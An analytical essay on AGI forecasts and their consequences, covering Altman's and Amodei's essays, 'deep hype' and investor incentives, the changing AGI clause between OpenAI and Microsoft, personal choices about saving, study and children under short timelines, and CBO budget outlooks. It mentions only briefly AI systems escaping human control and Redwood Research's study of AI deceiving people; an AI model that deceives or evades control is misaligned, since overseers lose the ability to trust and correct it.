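In "Three Observations" (February 2025), Altman predicted that many goods would eventually become far cheaper. His forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) were unusually specific. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) is about the dangers of AI, including systems that escape human control and governments that use AI to hold on to power. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each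 increase in intelligence.

### Four habits of argument

Barkett read the two 2024 essays closely for what their wording includes and leaves out. The essays share four rhetorical operations, Barkett finds, even though Altman and Amodei run competing companies, have different attitudes to risk and write very differently. Barkett concludes that these operations come at least partly from the position of the companies, not just from the two men's personalities.

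In the "self-exemption move", a writer criticises grand talk about AI and then engages in it. Amodei complains about company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then predicts the end of most diseases and an "eternal 1991" in which liberal democracy has won for good. Barkett distinguishes this from ordinary caution by asking whether the caveats narrow the claims that follow. Amodei's later caveats do narrow his claims, though his opening ones about prophets and propaganda don't. He doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one because of the bottlenecks he lists, and he leaves out mind uploading because it would probably take too long. As evidence that Altman makes the same move, Barkett cites a sentence in which Altman admits that AI will bring serious risks. Altman doesn't claim there to be unlike other people who hype AI, so the two essays are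 less alike in this respect than Barkett suggests.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting something that companies chose to build as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, followed by the Intelligence Age. Amodei writes that AI could bring humanity more quickly to where it "was already headed". Barkett also objects to Altman's three-word summary, "deep learning worked", because it leaves out the companies and investors who made it work. But Lockwood's *The Intelligence Age* quotes a longer version in which Altman does mention a decision, adding that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". The habit is older than these companies, since Ray Kurzweil placed AI in a sequence of epochs in 2005, long before he worked for a large technology company.

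A writer who uses "qualified acknowledgment" admits a problem and then treats it as minor. Altman does this with jobs when he says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. This may be true, but it does little to help a lamplighter who loses his income. Altman's warning about scarce computing power is perhaps a better example than any Barkett gives, because the remedy is to build more data centres, which OpenAI already wanted to do.

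Barkett thinks Amodei's numbers serve a similar purpose by making guesses look like calculations. Barkett describes them as ranging from a tenfold to a thousandfold speed-up, but the most extreme figure in the passage Barkett quotes is a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which is a speed-up of 100 to 200 times. Barkett is right that the numbers didn't come from a model, and Amodei himself calls them guesses.

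The last operation, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem essential to a good future without mentioning its business, for example through the word "we". When Altman writes that "we" learned to melt sand and turn it into computer chips, he means humanity, but the "we" who dedicated increasing resources to deep learning must be a much smaller group. Barkett says that neither essay mentions the commercial side of AI development, but Amodei does say that "powerful market forces" drive it, and that he worries about seeming to promote his own company. OpenAI soon used Altman's phrase "the Intelligence Age" commercially. In *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI explains that it bought its first television advertisement, during the Super Bowl, to mark the start of that age.

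Two essays are too few to show that a company's position produces these habits. Altman and Amodei may have copied each other, or people who expect AGI may simply write this way whether or not they run a company. Comparing their essays with those of academics who expect AGI but don't sell it would help separate these explanations. Barkett acknowledges that imitation may have played a part, and that close reading can't establish whether the essays persuade anyone. In the newer writings, Altman and Brockman treat the pace of AI as something people can choose when they ask rival companies to agree on limits, but they still assume that AI companies should be the ones to choose it.

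### Deep hype

Barkett studies how company leaders write about AGI, while Belsunces Gonçalves focuses more on why people keep investing. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises too vague and distant for anyone to check, and attributes the continued investment to a network of nine uncertainties, some about AGI itself and others about its consequences.

| Uncertainty | What nobody knows | Example |
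|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What counts as AGI | Most papers on AGI never define "general" |
| Application | What people would use it for | Demis Hassabis mentions curing diseases and colonising the galaxy |
| Temporal | When it will come | Amodei says perhaps 2026, perhaps much later |
| Value | How it would make money | OpenAI began as a non-profit with no plan for revenue |
| Governance | Who should control it | Altman warns senators of dangers that another witness calls distant |
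| Economic | What happens to work and prices | Altman promises abundance while workers fear for their jobs |
| Geopolitical | Which country would gain | American strategists compare AGI to nuclear weapons |
| Existential | Whether humanity survives | Some expect immortality and others extinction |
| Ethical | What people owe the future | The investor Marc Andreessen calls slowing down AI a form of murder |

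Managers can use uncertainty about one of these points to excuse a failure on another. If their company misses a date, they can say that they meant a more demanding kind of AGI, and if a product earns little, they can say that the real value will come later.

Venture capitalists have a particular reason to tolerate this. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty start-ups. If nineteen fail and one returns fifty times the money, the fund still turns $200 million into $500 million. For the fund, a 2% chance of a hundredfold return is worth more than an even chance of tripling its money. Its investors therefore care a great deal about how large a success could be, and a precise promise might rule out the largest ones. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors encourage founders to overpromise. A founder may also profit from the fears. Altman's other venture, Worldcoin, for example, sells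 itself as a way to take part in the economy in an age of AI.

The promises may still be true and sincere. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler reasonably wondered about the timing of Altman's essay, which was published while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion. But a geologist who sincerely believes she has found copper will also tell investors when she needs money to dig. Her motive gives them good reason to ask for drill samples, and only the samples can show whether the copper is there.

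AI has since done some of what Amodei and Altman predicted. Amodei said that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems, and OpenAI's model did so in the hundreds of papers the company published in October 2026. Those papers also fulfilled Altman's prediction that AI would produce new insights in 2026. Amodei said powerful AI would work on long tasks by itself, and METR has measured steady growth in the length of the software tasks AI can complete. Whether any system meets his whole definition is harder to judge, partly because the definition also includes writing extremely good novels.

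These results have made outdated some of the doubts about feasibility that Belsunces Gonçalves raised in 2025, citing researchers who thought language models could never lead to AGI. The argument was also flawed from the start, because if AGI has no agreed definition, nobody can call it infeasible without choosing one. Under an easily met definition, it may already exist, as two AI researchers cited in the paper argued in 2023.

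The account of investors' incentives still holds whether or not anyone can build AGI. The claim that nobody can check the promises is only partly right. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, so people can soon compare his date with events. Altman's "few thousand days" will eventually pass, though he could dispute what "few" means. Amodei's medical predictions are specific enough to test, but the time he allows for them starts only when powerful AI arrives. If cancer is still common in 2036, he can say that powerful AI arrived late. To prevent this, someone would have to settle in advance who decides when it has arrived.

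### The warning to investors

OpenAI began as a non-profit and created a company in 2019 to raise money. In its announcement, OpenAI said that the first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in, and that any excess would go to the non-profit. OpenAI hoped to work out how the company would earn these returns "only once we've created safe AGI".

OpenAI later put a warning on its website advising people to think of an investment in the company as a donation, because they might lose everything, as Heise's *Investments are donations* reported in 2024. One reason it gave was that it would be hard to know what money would be for once AGI existed. The warning was still there in 2025, when the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*.

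OpenAI's warning to investors about money after AGI gives them no particular reason to avoid OpenAI, because if money lost its use, government bonds, savings accounts and shares in other companies would be worthless too. An investor who believed this would have a reason to spend her money now, but not to choose a different investment. The warnings specific to OpenAI were more ordinary. The company might never make a profit, its mission came before profit, and there was a limit on what investors could earn. Most investors probably ignored the warning about money and asked how much they would make if money still mattered, since their returns would matter only in that case.

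### Turning AGI into a trigger

A contract can depend on an uncertain event as long as the parties can tell whether it has happened. If a customer owes a builder the last payment when the house is finished, the two need to agree on what "finished" means, who will decide, and what happens afterwards to avoid arguments. OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle the same questions for AGI.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and provided computing power in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced that it would license only "pre-AGI technologies". Once OpenAI had AGI, Microsoft would keep what it had already licensed but have no right to the new system. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the purpose was to prevent anyone from exploiting or abusing such a system commercially.

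Microsoft and OpenAI's contract defines AGI almost word for word as OpenAI's charter does. The 36-page contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The phrase "most economically valuable work" is clear enough for a statement of purpose, but as a contract term it leaves open whether to count kinds of work or the wages people earn from it, whether physical work counts, and which humans the machine has to beat.

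VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit would determine when the company had reached AGI, which its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft would not cover. One party to the deal would therefore decide alone when the exclusion applied. The directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors, but they also ran the organisation that would benefit.

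*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives thought the clause arbitrary and unenforceable, but that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed to it because the company was so far behind in AI. The company also accepted a restriction on developing AGI by itself. If AGI was decades away, Microsoft had given up very little for early access to the best models.

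As the models improved, the clause became more valuable to OpenAI even though nobody used it. Suppose Microsoft's access was worth $50 billion and a declaration of AGI had a one-in-five chance of surviving in court. Microsoft should have been willing to give up as much as $10 billion to remove that risk. OpenAI had reasons not to declare AGI, since doing so would have brought a lawsuit from its largest outside shareholder and a lot of attention from governments. But it could use the threat in bargaining as long as nobody knew how a court would rule.

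### A hundred billion dollars

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

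The $100 billion threshold protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a profitable year until 2029, so its directors could hardly claim in 2025 to have a system that could earn that much. The figure marked the point at which early investors, including Microsoft, would have received everything the profit caps allowed, and had nothing to do with intelligence. It meant that Microsoft would not lose the technology before it could expect that return.

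The profit test would give some odd results. A system that matched every human scientist might fail it if OpenAI gave the system away to hospitals, depending on how the parties judged what it could have earned. The test also still required judgement, because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits. Somebody would have had to forecast how much a new kind of machine could earn in an economy it might be about to transform. That forecast might have been as hard to agree on as the philosophical question of what counts as AGI, which it was meant to replace.

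### The expert panel

By 2025 Microsoft wanted either to remove the clause or to keep its exclusive access after AGI. OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, but Microsoft could veto major funding decisions that diluted its stake. In October both companies made concessions.

Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. After verification, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, but would lose its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at roughly 20%. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and OpenAI promised to buy another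 $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Adding a panel settled only who would decide whether AGI had been reached. A surveyor certifying that a house is finished can consult building standards and compare it with thousands of other houses, but Transformer noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. Its members would also have faced heavy pressure, since their verdict would have ended payments worth billions of dollars. But they would not have decided whether Microsoft kept the models, so a dispute over AGI became much less dangerous to the company.

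Another part of the agreement relied on computing power instead of a definition of AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to computing limits, which the companies set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, but engineers can measure it without deciding what counts as AGI.

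### From an event to a calendar

The panel was part of the contract for six months. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft responded with a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the terms of their partnership had not changed, including the definition of AGI and the process for judging it. But OpenAI also planned to offer products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Altman and Nadella personally negotiated new terms.

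Microsoft (2026) published those terms on 27 April. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, described the loss of exclusivity as news in July, but Microsoft had already agreed to it in April. The April terms appear to be still in force in late 2026.

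The difference is easiest to see by supposing that OpenAI builds AGI in 2029.

| Terms in force | Who has to agree that it is AGI | What Microsoft has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Older technology, but no right to the AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and the expert panel | The AGI until 2032, but no exclusivity, revenue share or research access |
| April 2026 | Nobody | A non-exclusive licence to the AGI until 2032, and payments until 2030 up to the limit |

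Under the original contract, Microsoft stood to lose most if AGI came early. Under the new terms, it can use an early AGI but has no licence to one that OpenAI builds in 2033, although it would still own a large part of OpenAI. Microsoft has begun to prepare for losing access. *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the company as trying to reach superintelligence by itself.

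OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, but it gave up a threat that had helped it bargain for years. It must keep paying through 2030 unless it reaches the limit first, even if it builds AGI or Altman announces it before then.

The lawyers found they could do without a definition of AGI because a date in 2032 gave both companies something to plan around. The date was enough for the companies because they mainly needed to know who would own what and who would pay whom. But the original clause was also meant to serve the public by keeping AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence, and a date can't do that. In the 80,000 Hours podcast *OpenAI*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer calls the end of the non-profit's exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public. He also credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware with rejecting an earlier plan that would have made the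 non-profit a minority shareholder without control.

The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation held 26% of the company after the reorganisation, worth about $130 billion, and that all shareholders now own the same traditional stock. The page no longer includes the warning about money. It now says that the Foundation will receive significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would require growth of about 17% a year until 2040, and shares would still have to be traded then.

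## Saving, study and children under short AGI timelines

The OpenAI Foundation will gain from its extra shares only if people still trade shares in 2040. Anyone who pays into a pension makes a similar assumption, and also assumes that they will live to draw it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not make either assumption. In October 2026 he said on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the head of *The Atlantic*, that he does not save for retirement and has put nothing into his 401(k), an American workplace pension account, for a decade. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Thompson asked whether Soares thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares said it looked that way to him.

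The 401(k) is weaker evidence than it seems, because Soares opened it at Google, which he left in 2014, and American workers can normally pay into such an account only from their wages at the firm that runs it. He would have stopped paying into it whatever he believed about AI. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement is better evidence, and he had said much the same to Wong for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a slightly different reason. He expected that by the time he could draw a pension, machines would be doing everything, if people were still around.

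Soares also told Thompson that he does not think this outcome is inevitable and does all he can to prevent it. This gives him a way to use his time and money now, which someone who merely expected to die would not have.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and his colleague Alain Enthoven made the same choice at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. They were in their late twenties and had read secret Air Force estimates of Soviet strength. Neither joined RAND's very generous retirement plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect (Ellsberg's memoir, quoted in Nielsen, 2026, *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner*). The estimates greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, and Ellsberg died in 2023 at the age of 92. His survival does not prove that the danger was small, since the world came close to nuclear war in 1962. But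 he and Enthoven would have been better off in the plan, even though they were sincere and had better information than almost anyone.

Other accounts are second-hand. In the forum essay *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a man who works on AI safety says that none of his colleagues pays in more than the minimum, because they all doubt they will need it. The title exaggerates, since they do pay the minimum. Nielsen mentions a report that some AI researchers have taken up smoking to show their confidence that AI will cure cancer before cigarettes kill them, though this may be a joke that a few people made at a party.

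In November 2026, a user of the forum LessWrong asked whether anyone had stopped saving, started working less or begun on a list of things to do before superintelligence (Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*). Both people who replied were against doing so, and one was being more careful with money than before, to get through whatever strange times were coming. Two replies are too few to show what the forum's members do, but this one shows that a person can take superintelligence seriously and save more because of it.

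### Leaving university and changing careers

Alice Blair, who entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told *Forbes* in 2025 that she had left because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might deceive people. Both left for jobs they considered urgent, so their cases are weak evidence about students who would leave without a job arranged.

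People at AI companies also encourage students to leave college early, though not because they expect the students to die. Sam Altman told a gathering of technology interns in August 2026 that four years was too long for college, as TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026) reports. In November Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advised promising students to join AI companies before finishing their degrees. He said that such hires had performed exceptionally well, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. They probably had, but a company that hires someone without a degree has usually already seen exceptional ability in them, so their success doesn't show that most students would do well to leave early. OpenAI also competes for promising students, so Brown's advice suits his employer.

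In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Shriram Krishnamurthi argues for staying in college. He notes that the people who most enjoy working with AI tend to be over 40 and already know a great deal, so they have questions saved up and can tell when an answer is wrong. He tells students that the purpose of college is to come out "as close to middle-aged as possible" in their thinking, which takes long practice without shortcuts. This is good advice if AI still needs knowledgeable people to direct and check it in 2030. If AGI could also do the checking, a student's judgement would lose much of its market value, although she might still be glad to have it.

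Expecting AGI can lead people to leave AI companies as well as join them. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 at 27, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gioino reports that Coxon had contacted Soares a day or two earlier, and that Soares suggested he think about organizing his co-workers instead of leaving. Soares later said he was glad Coxon had ignored him. Gioino also notes that Soares's warnings have reached a wider audience since the resignation. Although the two men agreed about the danger, they could not easily tell whether leaving or staying would do more good.

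### Deciding about children

People who decided about children because of AGI alone are harder to find. In *Maybe Baby*, Oliver (2026) describes a couple who would be happy never to have grandchildren, and who would understand if their children thought it cruel to bring anyone into such an uncertain world. The couple listed war, pandemics, climate change, AI and the price of housing. Oliver usually hears this argument from people in their late twenties and early thirties. He disagrees with them, and when he asks further he sometimes finds a more personal reason, such as an unhappy childhood or a lack of money. When AI is one of five reasons, a couple might well have made the same decision without it.

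AI also frightens some people who already have children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's primary school when she read warnings on her phone that AI could cause human extinction, and stopped in the street. Her fear was real, but many frightened parents will still make routine plans, such as booking dentist appointments.

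The writer Zvi thinks AI may well kill everyone, but he advises readers to have children if they want them. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that a child's life is worth having even if it is short, and that transformative AI may not come for a long time. A couple could agree that a short life is worth having and still worry about how their child's would end. When Soares was asked about living with such expectations, he referred to a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis hoped the atomic bomb would find people doing sensible, human things, such as bathing the children. Soares hoped it would find them lobbying for treaties.

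### What the polls measured

The people in these stories are unusual. Several work on AI risk, and journalists wrote about them because their choices were surprising. Learning how common such choices are would require surveying a representative sample, and the recent polls covered other topics.

| Poll | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 American adults | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years | 71% said fewer, and 5% said more |
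| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | American adults | Whether AI will reduce the number of jobs | About 70% thought so |
| Axios and Generation Lab, August 2026 | Americans aged 18 to 34 | Whether they or someone they know had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI | 27% believed so |

Young adults in the US have become more pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that this age group is also the most likely to think AI will harm them personally. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the youngest adults were again the most pessimistic about jobs.

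The question behind the 27% figure in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) also covered people the respondent knew, so the figure may overstate how many respondents were affected themselves. If one waiter loses his job to an ordering app, fifty of his friends can truthfully answer yes.

These polls don't show how many people have changed their saving, studies or family plans because they expected AGI, since none included a question about it. The answers about jobs don't show this either, because a woman who expects AI to take her job in ten years may save twice as much while she still has it, retrain, or do nothing. In a useful survey, researchers would ask people what they had changed before asking why, to avoid suggesting AI as the reason. They could check some of the answers against records of pension contributions.

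### One saving decision in numbers

In *Motivations and incentives around AGI*, Mironov (2026) lists several futures a person might prepare for: AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, AGI kills everyone, AGI serves everyone and brings abundance, or AGI serves a small elite. In the last case, people who own capital no longer need workers, and people without capital stay poor. Mironov suggests that someone who cares mainly about her own life should enjoy herself if she expects to die, wait if she expects abundance, and earn as much as she can now if she expects AGI to serve an elite. Since nobody knows which future is coming, she needs a mixture of these strategies.

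Suppose a 35-year-old woman is deciding whether to put another $1,000 into her pension or spend it today. Spending it has a value of 1 to her. Saving it has a value of 0 if she dies early, 0.1 if everything becomes abundant, 1 if life continues as now, and 3 if only owners of capital prosper, because savings would then matter much more than usual. These values and the odds below are only illustrations.

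| Future | Value of saving | First odds | Second odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dies early | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Abundance | 0.1 | 20% | 20% |
| Only owners of capital prosper | 3 | 20% | 5% |
| Life continues as now | 1 | 30% | 45% |
| **Expected value** | | **0.92** | **0.62** |

With the first odds, the sum is

(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.3 × 1) = 0.92

This is slightly below 1, so she does a little better by spending the money. The second set of odds moves 15 percentage points from the future in which owners prosper to the one in which life continues as now. This makes saving much less attractive, at 0.62, even though her chance of dying has not changed.

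Such decisions depend on the chance of abundance as well as the risk of extinction, though people usually argue as if only extinction mattered. With the first odds, saving would be as good as spending if the risk of early death fell from 30% to about 24% and the other futures became proportionally more likely. With the second odds, saving would be worth only 0.89 even if she were certain to survive, because she might end up in a world of abundance where she hardly needed the money.

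Both of the more exotic values are open to dispute. Mironov concedes that an ordinary person's savings may be too small to help her in a world run by owners, or that property rights may not survive. Changing the 3 to 0 would lower the expected value under the first odds to 0.32. One respondent to the LessWrong question pointed out that anyone who fears such a world also has a reason to try to prevent it.

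Elon Musk thinks abundance will make saving pointless, as Pavithran (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*. Varghese (2026) replies in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* that cheaper services matter less to most people than what happens to their pay and their biggest bills. A retired tenant might have free legal advice and an excellent AI tutor and still struggle to pay the rent, because AI cannot make more land in central Dubai. If abundance is like that, 0.1 is much too low. At 0.5, saving and spending would be equally good with the first odds.

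The calculation also applies only to the next $1,000. If life continues as it is now, the first savings a person makes are worth far more than the last, because they separate a very poor old age from a bearable one. Suppose her first $1,000 would be worth 4 in that future instead of 1. The expected value is then 1.82 with the first odds and 1.97 with the second, so she should save it. A moderate risk of early death is therefore a reason to save somewhat less, and only a very high risk is a reason to stop. The other person who replied on LessWrong wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the remaining 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them. By the same arithmetic, if life continued as now in that 20%, money would have to be worth five times as much there as today to justify saving it, which it might be for someone with no savings.

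### Hedging, and choices that are hard to undo

Some ways of saving are good in most of these futures. Many American employers add to their staff's pension contributions. If the woman's employer matched her $1,000 in full, the expected value of saving would double to 1.84 with the first odds and 1.24 with the second, so she should save in either case. She could also use a Roth IRA, a retirement account from which American savers can withdraw their own contributions at any time without tax or a penalty. A commenter on the pension essay added that means tests tend to ignore retirement accounts, so savings there may count less against her if she ever needs aid.

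*You can't really bet on doom* considers a person who borrows $100 to enjoy now and promises to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity survives. If money is equally useful to her now and in 2030, she should take the loan when she thinks survival is less than 50% likely. Doing so would let her answer people who ask why anyone who expects doom is still saving for retirement. But the loan would be weak evidence of her beliefs, because impatient people take out bad loans anyway. It is also the opposite of a hedge, because it leaves her poorer in the only future where she has to live with the result.

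A person who stops saving can start again later, though catching up is expensive, whereas someone who has smoked for twenty years cannot undo it. If a man could save $5,000 a year at a 5% return after inflation but saves nothing from 30 to 40, he will have about $235,000 less at 67. To make up the difference, he would have to save about $9,300 a year from 40 onwards instead of $5,000, which is unpleasant but possible on a good salary. A student who takes a leave of absence may be able to return to the same course, but one who just stops attending may lose the place and the funding.

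Waiting is not always the cautious choice either. A woman of 28 who wants children can reasonably wait five years to see what AI does, because she will probably still be able to have them. If she is 40, waiting five years may well mean deciding not to have children, so uncertainty about AGI is a poor reason to put off the decision.

### When nobody can know what the outcome will be like

These calculations assume that a person can say how good each future would be for her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't do this for some of life's largest decisions. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman can learn what being a parent is like for her only by becoming one, so she cannot work out beforehand how much she would value it by imagining it. Having a child may also change what she cares about, so she doesn't know whether to judge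 the result by her current values or her later ones. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to find out who she would become.

A common reply is that she can ask parents. Paul anticipates this with a story in which all your friends have become vampires and tell you it is wonderful. But what they like as vampires may be no guide to what you would like. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should give some weight both to her present values and to those she may have in future. Surveys of parents could help her guess what her future values would be.

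AGI fits part of Paul's account, since life after it might well be unlike anything people have known and might change what they want. The usual replies, which are to ask people who have had the experience or to consult surveys of them, help even less here than with parenthood, because nobody has yet lived in a world with AGI.

But Paul is writing about decisions, and hardly anyone will get to decide whether to live in a world with AGI. A prospective parent can decline to have a child, but the woman with the pension can only prepare for whatever other people build. To do that, she needs to know whether money will buy things she wants, not what the future will feel like or whether she will enjoy it. She can already be fairly sure that in most futures she will want food, a home and medical care. Paul's problem is serious mainly for the 0.1 assigned in the sum to savings in a world of abundance.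 If people there came to want costly things that nobody has thought of yet, savings might be worth a great deal.

If everyone goes through the change together, whether to have it becomes a political decision, and people may disagree even if they have the same forecast. In an example Mironov invents, AGI built in three years has a 20% chance of killing everyone and, if it does not, a 20% chance of curing all illness, including ageing. If people pause and build it in fifteen years, the chance that it kills everyone falls to 5%, and the chance of a cure if it does not is still 20%. A selfish person of 30 should want the pause, since he will very probably still be alive in fifteen years. A woman of 75 might have a 90% chance of living another three years and a one-in-three chance of living another fifteen. Her chance of being cured is about 14% without the pause and 6% with it, so she may prefer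 not to pause. Neither of them has to know what living for 300 years would be like to form these preferences, though they might disagree about whether they would want to.

Parents face both problems at once. A couple can learn a good deal about parenthood from other parents, such as what the sleepless nights are like. But those parents raised their children in a world without AGI, so they cannot say what career a child born in 2027 should prepare for.

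### If the short timelines are wrong

Critics think that people who act on short timelines may do themselves serious harm. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, points out that anyone who copies Soares gives up any employer contributions and may end up living on Social Security, which pays the average retired American $2,095 a month. Soares is the president of an institute and has written a widely discussed book. A nurse who followed his example would have much less to fall back on, and she would have to cover her own bills if he and Brown turned out to be wrong.

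A second criticism is that estimates of the risk are too unreliable to act on. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that human extinction is so far outside ordinary experience that people should heavily discount any estimate of its likelihood. On this view, nobody knows the odds or ever will, because the experiment can't be run a hundred times. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, adds that there is no consensus that AI could cause extinction, and that attention to extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

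The same is true of any single election, yet people sensibly act on the odds of who will win. Election forecasters have track records that people can check, and forecasters of AI progress now have some too, but nobody can build a track record of correctly predicting human extinction. So it is reasonable to discount estimates of extinction more heavily than estimates of what AI will be able to do. This discount can change the decision. If the woman with the pension halves her 30% risk of early death and adds the other 15 points to life continuing as now, the value of saving in the first case rises from 0.92 to 1.07.

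In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an Irish Times columnist asks whether to invest in a pension at such odds, and observes that humanity would still have an almost 90% chance of being here. If nothing else changed, that risk would reduce the expected value of a pension contribution by a tenth. This might justify spending slightly more on a holiday, but hardly giving up saving for old age.

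People who expect AGI soon can also reply that ordinary plans are harmful if their forecast is right. A student who borrows $150,000 to train for a profession that machines take over in 2031 will still owe the money. Someone who puts off seeing her parents until she retires may never get the chance. Zvi therefore recommends saving most, though not all, of what one would otherwise have saved. One of the LessWrong replies warns against going too far in the other direction, since hurrying through a list of lifelong ambitions makes sense only if superintelligence would take the opportunities away. A man who has always wanted to see Venice has good reasons to go next spring, whatever happens with AI, and he can pay for the trip without emptying his pension.

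## Public budgets and climate targets

Americans who stop saving because they expect AGI can still draw a Social Security pension if the government can afford to pay it in the 2050s. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, projects federal finances that far ahead. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, a summary by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, reports that CBO projects federal debt to grow from about 100% of GDP today to 175% in 2056. AGI plays almost no part in this projection. Others want public policy to rely on AGI, as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested for climate change in 2024.

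### How AI enters the budget outlook

CBO bases its estimate of what the economy can produce on the number of workers, the buildings and equipment they use, and total factor productivity, which is how much firms produce with a given amount of labor and capital. According to *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025), the agency's long-run figure for productivity growth starts from a weighted average of the past 25 years, which it then adjusts for anything unusual. A technology that has barely affected output so far has little effect on that average, so CBO has to account for AI mainly through the adjustment.

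The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth for AI over the coming decade and has published no figure for later years, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that output will be 1% higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) puts total growth at an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

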